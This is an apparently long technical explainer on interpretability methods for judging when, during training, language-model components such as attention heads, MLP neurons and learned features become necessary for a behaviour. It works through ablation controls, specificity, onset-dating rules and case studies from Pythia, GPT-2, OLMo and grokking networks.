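Suppose a model gets 80% of items right when intact, 70% with random components ablated as a control, and 30% with the circuit ablated. Necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Ablating the circuit lowers accuracy by 50 points, but ablating random components lowers it by 10, so only the other 40 points count towards necessity. A value of 0 means that the circuit mattered no more than random components, and a negative value means that it mattered less.

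On a necessity curve, this measure can change because of the control alone, as in these invented figures:

| Checkpoint | Intact | Control ablated | Circuit ablated | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 76% | 36% | 0.50 |
| Late | 80% | 52% | 36% | 0.20 |

Ablating the circuit does the same damage at both checkpoints, so necessity falls only because ablating random components does more damage at the late one. Necessity also can't exceed the control accuracy divided by the intact accuracy, which is 0.65 at the late checkpoint. If the control ablation destroys the behaviour completely, no circuit can appear necessary. Researchers should therefore plot the intact, control and circuit-ablated accuracies alongside the ratio.

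### Necessity does not show specificity

A component can pass this test for one task because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani checked for this by ablating the circuits of other tasks. For each of their six tasks, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy drop from the task's own circuit − average drop from the other five tasks' circuits

When the circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own, even though most of these circuits were clearly necessary by the control-based measure.

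The main reason is that the circuits share many components. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in EAP-IG's circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Even when only the components unique to a task's circuit were ablated, other tasks were usually harmed about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since ablating its unique components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

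Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP, but they varied more between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. A researcher who switches to neurons therefore gains specificity but follows a much smaller part of what the model uses on any one prompt.

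These results come from finished models, but they suggest a precaution for training studies. A rising necessity curve may mean only that the model has begun to rely on an MLP block for all text. The researcher can test this by measuring the effect of the same ablation on an unrelated task the model can already do. If both curves rise together, the onset isn't specific to the behaviour under study.

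### A test of head ablation in GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* applies several of these checks to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. It began with the coding error mentioned earlier, which zeroes the wrong numbers. The output of an attention block is a sum over its heads,

output = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_H W_H

where zₕ is the vector that head h computes, and Wₕ is the part of the output matrix that converts it into a contribution to the residual stream. The correct procedure is to set zₕ to zero before the multiplication, which removes exactly one term. The faulty code did the multiplication first and then zeroed a head-sized slice of the output.

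If two heads produce the numbers 3 and 1, and an output matrix turns them into their sum and difference, the output is (4, 2). Without the first head, the matrix receives 0 and 1, so its output should be (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the matrix's output instead gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Because of this mixing, the two methods gave almost unrelated results (r = 0.057, with no shared heads in the top five). The error is easy to miss because the faulty code runs normally and still produces a ranking. The paper's tests catch it by checking that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers at the input to the output matrix, and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

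With the correct method, the paper measured how much each head contributed to copying. Each prompt contained four random words followed by the first three again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Before measuring any effects, the paper split 200 prompts into 100 for selecting heads and 100 for testing them. The score was the log-probability of the right word rather than accuracy, because the intact model got 99.5% of the prompts right. Removing the five selected heads one at a time lowered this score on the test prompts by an average of 0.412 nats.

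The paper then compared the selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model, and with another 1,000 matched to the layers of the selected heads. Three of the selected heads were in the first layer, for example, so each layer-matched draw included three of that layer's other nine heads. The average effects were 0.029 nats for the unrestricted draws and 0.051 nats for the layer-matched ones. No draw had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

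These draws needed no extra ablations, since every head had already been measured and the results could be averaged for each random set of five. But this works only for claims about heads removed one at a time. A control for a group ablation requires a new run of the model for every draw.

The evidence for specificity was much weaker. The paper subtracted each head's effect on an arithmetic task from its effect on copying. The selected heads had an average difference of 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The five heads therefore matter for copying but may also matter for other tasks. Three of them are in the first layer, where induction heads can't form, which fits this reading.

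The paper repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a related model with 72 heads. The results of the faulty and correct methods were again almost uncorrelated (r = 0.001), and the selected heads again exceeded both controls. This time they were also clearly specific to copying (p = 0.001). The paper tested only finished models from one family, and it used only zero ablation, one way of splitting the prompts and one comparison task. Its checks would be quick enough to run at many checkpoints. The main GPT-2 analysis took about 200 seconds on a CPU, so 20 checkpoints would take little more than an hour.

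### Random seeds as the unit of replication

A thousand control draws from one model still cover only one training run. A run with a different random seed may develop the same function in other heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found this for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models. Across seeds and model sizes, these heads tended to appear at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably. In Pythia 14M, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

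A head's number therefore identifies it only within its own run. Averaging the curve for "layer 3, head 2" over ten seeds would combine heads with unrelated functions. It is better to apply the same selection rule separately in each run, with its own controls, and then compare onset dates, layers and effect sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this for heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words, repeating its analysis at all 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia 14M seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) matches heads by their attention scores, which can be compared directly between runs because they describe relations between tokens.

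For claims about training in general, the sample size is the number of runs, not the number of prompts, heads or checkpoints. In Yao and colleagues' study, all ten Pythia 410M seeds changed their three leading heads between step 2,000 and the end of training. This is good evidence that such changes are common at this model size, but not that they always happen. Even if only 74% of runs changed their leading heads, all ten runs in a sample of ten would do so about 5% of the time.

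Two of those ten seeds also had spikes in training loss, and the number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply at those spikes. Someone who studied only one of these two runs might have reported late growth of the circuit as a normal part of learning grammar.

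## Finding when a component becomes required

To tell whether a model came to depend on a component before or after it could do the task, researchers have to determine from the necessity curve when the component became required. Judging this by eye from a plot is unreliable, because where the curve seems to start rising depends on the scale of the axes and the noise in the measurements.

### A rule for dating onset

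Let N_control(t) be the average necessity of the matched random controls at checkpoint t. The component's excess effect is

E(t) = N(c,t) − N_control(t)

The onset is the first checkpoint from which E(t) stays at or above δ, a margin fixed in advance, for a specified period of further training.

As in Li and Subramani's measure, subtracting the controls removes changes that affect the whole model.

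The margin is necessary because with a significance test alone, the date would depend on the number of prompts. Suppose E rises by 0.1 logits every 1,000 steps. With a standard error of 0.2, E exceeds two standard errors at about step 4,000. A hundred times as many prompts would cut the standard error to 0.02 and move the date to step 400. With δ = 0.3, the true effect passes the margin at step 3,000 however many prompts are used, and more prompts only make the estimate of that date more precise.

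It helps to report the dates for two or three margins. If a margin of 0.1 gives step 2,000 and a margin of 0.5 gives step 40,000, the component became required gradually, and no single date describes the change well.

Requiring the effect to last for several checkpoints makes false detections less likely. Suppose a component never matters, but noise pushes its measured effect over the margin at 5% of checkpoints. Across 20 independent checkpoints, the probability of at least one false crossing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, while the probability of three in a row is about 0.2%. The real probability of three in a row will be higher, because researchers use the same prompts at every checkpoint, which makes the errors correlated.

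Researchers should state in steps or tokens how long a component must stay required for its onset to count, since three consecutive Pythia checkpoints can span 384 steps early in training (128, 256 and 512) but 2,000 steps later on. The required period shouldn't extend to the end of training by default, because a component required for only part of the run would then have no onset.

### Three dates and their order

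The onset of necessity defined above, or the necessity date, is easy to confuse with two other dates. The pattern date is when the component first shows its characteristic activity, such as an induction head attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The behaviour date is when the intact model reaches a stated score on the task. The order of the three dates suggests how the component came into use, though each order also has a more mundane explanation.

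| Order | What it suggests | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern before necessity | The component formed before the rest of the model could use its output | The model scored too low for an ablation to show any loss |
| Necessity before behaviour | The mechanism grew for some time before it was strong enough to decide the answer | The behaviour has a stricter threshold |
| Behaviour before necessity | The model first did the task in another way, or had a substitute for the component | A ceiling effect hid the component's earlier contribution |
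| Necessity before pattern | The component first helped by doing something else | The pattern score misses part of what the component does |
| All three in the same interval | The component may have been the last missing part | A common cause, or checkpoints too far apart to show an order |

Ablation can show that a component is required before the behaviour appears only if the score registers partial progress, as logit difference does. Accuracy is near its floor until the behaviour appears, so ablation can't lower it much before then, and the component tends to first test as required when the behaviour appears.

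The thresholds can also create an order that isn't there. Suppose a head's attention to the right token, its ablation effect and the model's accuracy all rise together in a straight line from step 1,000 to step 3,000. If the thresholds are 25% of the final value for attention, 50% for the ablation effect and 90% for accuracy, the dates are 1,500, 2,000 and 2,800. The attention pattern would seem to form first, then the head to become necessary, then the behaviour to appear, even though the three curves are identical. Any claimed order should still hold when the threshold is half of each curve's total rise, which in this example gives step 2,000 for all three.

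### Induction heads: three changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues had unusually good data for comparing the three dates. They trained twelve small models, with one to six layers and with or without MLP blocks, for 10,000 steps each, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. Induction heads formed in these models between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, a window covering about 40 checkpoints. Their full-scale models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints across all of training.

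Their prefix-matching scores show when the attention pattern appeared, and their in-context learning score (the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens) shows when the behaviour appeared. To find when heads became necessary, they zeroed them one at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens. In models with at least two layers, all three changes happened in the same period of training.

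Two changes can happen at the same point in training because they share a common cause, which is why the experiment with an altered architecture matters. Olsson and colleagues also trained each of the twelve models only once, on the same text in the same order, so the models aren't independent observations. The same transition did appear, though, when they used a different dataset made up of books.

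The training schedule can also produce a change at a particular step. Here the learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so its warm-up overlapped with the start of the window. A reduction in weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) at step 4,750 caused a visible bend in a measure of prefix matching computed from the weights. This happened well after the induction heads had formed, but a similar bend in another study could be mistaken for an onset.

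Removing most of the other heads increased the models' in-context learning score, which seems paradoxical. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or by using earlier text. If an ablation damages that knowledge, earlier text can help with more tokens, because the model no longer predicts them without it.

Invented numbers show how the score improves while the model gets worse:

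| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary head removed | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

The ablation raises the loss at both positions, but raises it more at the 50th token, where the model has less earlier text to rely on. The head therefore has a necessity of −0.1 by this score, even though removing it makes the model's predictions worse. When a score is the difference between two quantities, both are worth plotting.

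This also affects the controls. If removing an induction head reduces the gap by 0.10 and removing a control head increases it by 0.03, the excess effect is 0.13. Nearly a quarter of that comes from the control ablation damaging ordinary prediction.

Olsson and colleagues used a second measure that avoids relying on one summary score. They recorded the loss on 10,000 separate tokens at the start and end of the window, and computed the direction of change

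u = (L_end − L_start) / |L_end − L_start|

where each L is a list of 10,000 losses. Ablating a head gives another list of changes, L_ablated − L_intact, and its dot product with u shows whether the ablation repeats or reverses the transition. For induction heads the product was negative, so removing them partly undid what the model had learned in the window.

Two exceptions show why researchers need to measure a head's attention pattern separately from whether the behaviour requires that head. In the six-layer attention-only model, one head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but removing it also resembled reversing the transition. In the six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either case.

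### Modular addition: the mechanism forms before the test score jumps

The clearest case of a component becoming required before the behaviour appears comes from a much simpler network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Such networks can show grokking, where they soon get the training examples right but keep failing on unseen ones until much later, when their performance on those improves abruptly.

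The finished network treats addition as rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is an angle of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. In general, for addition modulo p, the network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. A standard identity then gives the sum:

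cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, the network can compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. It uses only a few key frequencies w. When Nanda and colleagues removed these from the finished network, performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" applies two ablations throughout training. Excluded loss is the loss after removing all the key frequencies, and restricted loss is the loss after keeping only those frequencies. The difference between excluded loss and ordinary loss measures how necessary the key frequencies are, while restricted loss tests how far they are sufficient.

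Excluded loss avoids the usual floor effect because researchers can compute it on the training examples, which the network memorises long before it can handle unseen ones. Ablation can therefore reduce performance even at that early stage. Removing a few frequencies does little harm while the network relies on memorised answers, because memorisation is spread over all frequencies, but it does much more damage once the network has begun to use rotation for the same examples.

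| Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Falls along with training loss | No clear progress yet | High |
| Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

Seminar slides on the paper from 2026 describe the sequence. During circuit formation the network comes to depend on rotation, but the memorised answers still interfere on unseen examples. The sudden improvement comes when training removes the parts that did the memorising. The behaviour date therefore marks the end of a gradual process and falls long after the mechanism formed.

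The example doesn't show that researchers could have predicted the jump, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to remove. Barez and colleagues note that such measures typically come from analysing the mechanism at the end of training. They also describe grokking as the setting where the method has worked most completely. Language models have no single formula to recover, and they rarely have a large set of memorised answers on which an ablation could reveal a new mechanism early.

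### Attention patterns on either side of a jump

When the attention pattern and the behaviour appear between the same two checkpoints, we can't tell from their timing which one delayed the other. Baherwani and colleagues addressed this by transplanting attention patterns, as described earlier.

The researchers defined emergence on a single prompt, as the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. In one prompt, an earlier pattern recurred and the model had to continue it. They ran ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this repetition task, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size.

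To choose which attention patterns to transplant, they took the model from just before the jump, gave it one head's later pattern at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In the repetition task, the heads whose patterns raised it most included one that now attended to the previous token and another that now attended to the token to be copied. One checkpoint earlier, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

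The transplant recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had most of the other components it needed. It could use the copied information once its heads attended to the right positions. This suggests the attention patterns were the last major part to form, although the checkpoints were too far apart to show the order directly.

The experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, which they call an ablation, doesn't show that the later model needed the chosen heads, because other heads might have produced the same result. The reverse experiment, imposing the earlier patterns on the later model, would test that. The original experiment also used the same prompt to choose the heads and to measure their combined effect, which may have inflated the measured recovery.

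Their search method takes about eight tests instead of one for each of the 154 checkpoints. They tested the final checkpoint and then repeatedly halved the remaining interval. They reported the midpoint of the last interval, so a jump between steps 5,000 and 6,000 was recorded as 5,500. The method works only if a model that has learned the task never loses it again, which they checked for their tasks. Necessity curves often don't meet that condition. If a model needs a head from step 3,000 to step 30,000 but not at the end, the search would wrongly indicate that the model never needed it.

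### Heads that first push towards the wrong answer

A component with a large effect can also harm the behaviour, unlike the components discussed so far. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) describe a group of heads that has a large harmful effect early in training. They studied IOI, the recipient-naming task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They counted a prompt as correct if the right name had a higher logit than the other name.

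An untrained model scores about 50% on this comparison. Early in training, the Pythia models did worse because they favoured the repeated name. Accuracy fell to a low point, which Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, of 32% for Pythia 160M, 29% for Pythia 410M and 36% for Pythia 1B. In nine further runs of the 160M model, with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, the floor averaged 28%. The models were still improving at ordinary text prediction during this period. They also rarely produced either name as their top choice, and at the 160M floor they chose some other token on nearly 99% of prompts. The dip is therefore a change in relative preference between the two names, which a user would not have noticed.

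To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose removal improved the answer at the floor. They chose the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on names and sentence templates not used to choose them. They ablated each head by replacing its output at the last token with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. Averaging over many names reduces the risk that the replacement improves the answer merely by inserting a competing name, as output from a single other prompt could.

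The table uses the definition of necessity given at the start, so a negative value means the model preferred the right name more strongly without the heads.

| Model | Floor | Heads removed | Necessity at the floor (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Step 2,000 | 21 of 144 | −0.804 |
| Pythia 410M | Step 2,000 | 17 of 384 | −0.285 |
| Pythia 1B | Step 1,000 | 22 of 128 | −0.381 |
| Separately trained 160M | Step 2,850 | 12 of 144 | −0.180 |

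In a second test, Dahiya and Blondin left the text unchanged but replaced the information that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name with information about the other name. The heads then supported the substituted name, which showed that they were copying whichever name they read. In Pythia 160M, the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26 and the original name's logit fell by 2.03.

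The finished models also have heads that lower the repeated name's logit. In Pythia 160M, the most important of these gave the second mention of the repeated name 0.9% of its attention at the floor, 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. The finished model depended heavily but not completely on this head, since replacing its output lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy stayed at 78%.

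Giving the floor model the head's final weights raised its logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85 and its accuracy from 32% to 69%. Multiplying the immature head's own output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36%, so the head had yet to learn its later function and was not just performing it too weakly.

### Dating harm and help separately

Dahiya and Blondin compared the timing most closely in the separately trained model, which had checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip. They applied the same intervention to the copying group and to a group of 15 suppressing heads chosen from the finished model. The copying group was reliably harmful from step 1,800, and the suppressing group became reliably helpful at step 6,000. The copying group's harm may have begun earlier, because step 1,800 was the first checkpoint in the comparison.

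The evidence for the copying group is weakest in this separately trained model. Dahiya and Blondin compared the selected heads with 200 control groups, matched by layer, attention to the names and several other properties. In the public Pythia 160M, removing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.09, while removing the best control group improved it by 0.06. In the separately trained model, the figures were 0.319 and 0.316. The copying group would fail an onset rule there that required its effect to exceed that of its strongest control by any useful margin. The order of harm before help is better supported than the exact steps, because it also appeared in the public 160M model.

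Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs showed a related reversal. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP block's output with its output on a matched prompt without a repeated name. Separately, they replaced the output of the head that would become the main suppressor with that head's average output.

| Necessity (logits) | Run 1, step 1,500 | Run 1, end | Run 2, step 1,500 | Run 2, end |
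|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP block | −1.12 | +4.08 | −1.47 | +4.61 |
| Future suppressing head | 0.00 | +1.93 | 0.00 | +1.51 |

The MLP block was harmful at first and later became essential, while the suppressing head initially had no effect. A plot of absolute effects would hide the MLP block's reversal, because the block would look important at both checkpoints. If its effect passed through zero between them, the block would appear to be required, then not required, then required again.

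In OLMo 1B, interfering with the model's representation of the second mention gave a necessity of −0.045 after 4 billion tokens and +5.14 at the end of training. The early value's confidence interval excluded zero, so the harm was statistically reliable, but it was less than a hundredth the size of the later benefit. Counting only effects larger than 0.1 logits would rule it out.

Absolute values also turn noise into an apparent effect. If a component does nothing and its measured effect is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute effect is

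σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

Testing more checkpoints or seeds doesn't bring this average closer to zero. If the measurements get noisier during training, for example because the logits grow, the absolute curve rises even though the component still does nothing.

### Dating learned features

The same issue arises with learned features, which researchers extract from a model's activations with a second, smaller network. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, wanted to date features involved in subject–verb agreement. They used a crosscoder, which learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints, because features extracted separately from each checkpoint are hard to match up. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features each on the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B.

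They first looked for checkpoints where accuracy or the activations changed sharply. Pythia 1B went from near chance to over 90% on agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so one crosscoder compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For each feature, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero on the log-probability gap between the right and wrong verb. They used gradients to approximate this effect, which is much cheaper than running thousands of ablations. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total:

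share at checkpoint i = |effect at i| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|)

A feature that detects the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the three checkpoints, while one for plural nouns describing people had 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. The plural feature gained nearly all its influence after 1 billion tokens. With only three checkpoints, its onset could be anywhere between 1 and 4 billion tokens.

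These shares are a quick way to find features whose role may have changed, but they can't establish when a model came to need one. The formula discards both the sign and the size of the effect, so very different histories can look the same, as in these invented cases:

| Effects at three checkpoints | Shares | History |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4, 0, +0.4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Helpful, then irrelevant, then helpful again |
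| −0.4, 0, +0.4 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Harmful, then irrelevant, then helpful |
| +0.004, 0, +0.004 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | Close to irrelevant throughout |

Bayazit and colleagues calculate the signed effects before taking absolute values, so a study of onset could report them without extra computation. It could then apply the rule twice, dating the onset of help when E(t) reaches +δ and the onset of harm when it reaches −δ. A rule based on absolute effects would count the copying heads in Dahiya and Blondin's separately trained model as required from step 1,800, even though the model would have done better without them at that step.

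## Components that are required early and not later

A component's necessity curve can rise during training and later fall back towards zero, even though the model can still perform the behaviour. Another component may have taken over its role, or the component may be working exactly as before while something else about the model or the test has changed, so the fall alone does not show that the component is no longer used.

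### Five explanations for a falling curve

Suppose the score is a logit difference. The drop from ablating component c then depends on how much c contributes in the intact model, D, and on how much of this the other components make up for when c is gone, R:

N(c,t) = D(c,t) − R(c,t)

If a head contributes 2 logits early in training and nothing makes up for the loss when the head is removed, N is 2. If N is 0.2 later in training, the head may contribute only 0.2 logits by then, or it may still contribute 2 while other heads make up 1.8 of that when it is removed.

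| Explanation | What the component does in the intact late model | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|
| The role moved to another component | Contributes little or nothing | Another component's necessity rises over the same period |
| The component changed role inside the circuit | Contributes at a different step | Its attention pattern changes, but its necessity doesn't fall to zero |
| It stopped contributing | Contributes nothing | No successor appears |
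| A backup appeared | Contributes as before | Removing both components does far more damage than removing either |
| The measurement changed | Contributes as before | The intact model's score, the random controls or the effect of the replacement value changes |

A component can stop contributing without another component taking over its role. In the modular addition network described earlier, training removed the parts that had memorised the answers once the network could compute them using rotation, and no other parts took over the memorising.

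When a study selects heads by their attention patterns, a head that has moved to another step of the same mechanism looks as if it is no longer involved, so its change of role is easy to miss.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. For instance, a head whose role has moved to another component may still be able to perform that role if the other component fails.

### Induction heads that left the circuit and one that stayed

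*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tested several of these explanations on heads that had lost their induction pattern, ablating them both when the circuit formed and at the end of training. Each prompt was a 256-token sequence in which a random token A was followed by a random token B. After some filler, A appeared again, and the model had to predict B.

The formation and final circuits shared only about a third of their heads, and their Jaccard index stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 under looser and stricter selection thresholds. Heads that join later also lower the index, so a low value doesn't always mean that heads dropped out. OLMo 1B, for example, kept all of its early induction heads. Its index was a third and its final circuit had three heads, so one was there from the start and two joined later. Only Pythia 1B and OLMoE lost strong induction heads.

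The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from zeroing different groups of heads. A dash marks combinations that the paper doesn't report.

| Heads removed | What they did by the end | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: three early induction heads | Attended mainly to the first token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: final induction circuit | Induction | – | −3.8 |
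| OLMoE: early heads that lost the pattern | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these, in layer 6 | Detected repeated tokens | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another of these, in layer 10 | Attended mainly to the first token | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | Induction | −1.7 | −4.3 |

In Pythia 1B, the evidence favours the view that the role moved to other heads. By the final checkpoint, the three early heads had become attention sinks, and removing them did not harm performance on the task. Removing the final circuit at that checkpoint caused a loss 2.9 standard deviations beyond the random controls, so the test could still detect heads that mattered. That circuit included a layer 7 head that had shown no induction pattern at formation. Zero ablation makes the null result for the early heads more convincing because it removed their constant output as well as their information, and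 the model needed neither for this task.

The label "attention sink" alone would not have shown this. By the end of training, all eight heads in layer 4 of Pythia 1B counted as sinks, and one of them was also the model's strongest induction head. A head can pass both tests because each compares attention to one position with attention to an average position. For example, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the first token and 30% on the token to copy scores highly on both.

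The OLMoE head in layer 6 seems to have changed role. At formation, it attended to the token to be copied 156 times as strongly as to an average position. By the end of training, it attended to that token no more than to an average position, and attended instead to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it still lowered the score by 3.1 points, 5.5 standard deviations beyond the controls. This was close to the effect of removing the layer 3 head mentioned earlier, which detected repeated tokens throughout training. Removing the former induction head in layer 10, which had become an attention sink, made almost no difference.

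It is less clear how the model uses this information. The standard induction mechanism doesn't need a separate head to detect the repetition. Perhaps a later head in OLMoE uses the position of the earlier copy to find the token after it. Comparing full ablation with pattern-preserving ablation could test this.

### How the low final accuracy affects the comparison

At the end of training, the models got only about 4 to 5% of these prompts right, so no ablation could lower accuracy by more than about 5 points. Removing heads at formation had lowered it by 10.2 points, so the intact models must have scored at least 10% then. They had become worse at this artificial task by the end, so part of the fall in necessity reflects a change in the behaviour.

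The floor matters most for OLMoE's early heads as a group, whose effect fell from 10.3 points to 4.0. If OLMoE's final accuracy was 4 to 5%, a drop of 4.0 points is 80 to 100% of it, so as a share of performance these heads may have been as necessary at the end as at the start. The conclusion still holds for Pythia 1B, because the early heads' effect fell to zero, not just to the new maximum.

Scoring the log-probability of the right token would have avoided most of this difficulty.

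Each test used at most eight random control groups, so the results given in standard deviations are rough. The paper also had only one training run per model, and another run of the same model might lose different heads, or none. OLMoE is the only model in which an induction head began detecting repeated tokens, and the paper doesn't claim that this is typical of OLMoE's architecture.

### Subject–verb agreement passes to a third head

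Yao and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, which can be measured over more of training because Pythia models learn it by about step 2,000 and mostly keep it. In ten runs of Pythia 410M, the median accuracy was 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end, while the median log-probability gap in favour of the right verb barely changed (3.35 and 3.39). They used mean ablation with averages from agreement prompts, so growth in a head's constant output shouldn't distort the curves.

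Three heads carried most of the information about the subject's number in Pythia 1B. In the table, L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15, counting from 0. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. Sufficiency is how far the model moves towards the other verb when the head's output from the opposite sentence is inserted.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | Under 2% |
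| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

L15H7 lost influence while L13H7 gained it, as one would expect if the role moved. L15H2 also declined but kept a smaller part of the role. The change was gradual, and at step 8,000 all three heads still had a substantial effect.

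L15H7's score probably fell because the head itself contributed less, not just because a backup appeared. The score can't distinguish these explanations, because it is the lower of two quantities and a fall in necessity alone could reduce it. In a separate measurement, Yao and colleagues swapped only the information that each head carries from the subject to the last token of the prompt. For L15H7, the effect fell from 0.505 at step 5,000 to 0.039 at the end of training. If the head were still contributing as before and merely had a backup, the swap would usually still push the answer towards the other verb.

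This doesn't show whether L15H7 could resume its old role if L13H7 failed. At the end of training, replacing L13H7's output with its mean lowered the log-probability gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so about a third of the preference for the right verb remained. L15H2 could account for some of what remained, as could heads that contribute more when L13H7 is missing.

The neurons that feed these heads had a different history. Yao and colleagues took the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each of three positions and measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through a particular head:

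effect through head h = (neuron's sufficiency) − (neuron's sufficiency with h held fixed)

If holding L15H7 fixed cuts a neuron's sufficiency from 10% to 2%, most of the neuron's influence reaches the answer through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15H7. Later, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13H7. A neuron could therefore stay in the circuit while the head it acted through changed.

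L13H7 also behaves somewhat differently from the two layer 15 heads it replaced. Those heads read almost entirely from the subject, whereas L13H7 came to read partly from the preposition after the subject. Layer 15 is the last layer, so no later layer can process its heads' output. L13H7's output passes through two more layers, and the final circuit that Yao and colleagues constructed includes eight neurons in those layers that respond to it.

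Whether the model kept the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes it. Tigges and colleagues conclude that algorithms persist while their components change, including for subject–verb agreement. At the level they study, heads and whole MLP blocks, this fits Pythia 1B, where a head carries the subject's number to the verb's position both early and late in training. At the level of neurons, the late model has a different route with additional steps.

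### What a shrinking set of neurons means

The number of neurons in the circuit also fell. In Pythia 1B, the smallest set at the subject's position that met the 50% thresholds described earlier had 555 neurons at step 2,000, 83 at step 5,000 and 31 at the end of training, with some fluctuation in between.

A neuron can drop out of the smallest set that makes up at least half the total contribution without contributing any less itself. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1 to a total of 10, so that five of them make up half. If two grow to 6 and the other eight stay at 1, the total is 20 and those two make up more than half, so the set shrinks from five neurons to two.

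In this example the total doubled, but the model's preference for the right verb hardly changed after step 2,000. If the neurons' contributions roughly add up, others must have shrunk as the leading ones grew. So many of the early neurons probably came to matter less, although the size of the set doesn't show which ones.

A check with a fixed number of neurons supports this. Yao and colleagues measured how much the 1,024 top-ranked neurons added to the necessity of the attention heads. The top 16 alone could provide 12% of this gain at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training. However, the course of the decline depends on the threshold. When they required 70% necessity and sufficiency instead of 50%, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the final checkpoint. They think this is probably because the late circuit relies more on neurons at the verb position, which this count leaves out.

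### How often the leading head changes

The handover seen in Pythia 1B also occurred in six of ten runs of Pythia 410M, where the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The leading head stayed the same in the other four. In three of the six runs, the new leading head was in an earlier layer, as in Pythia 1B. It was in a later layer in two runs and in the same layer in one.

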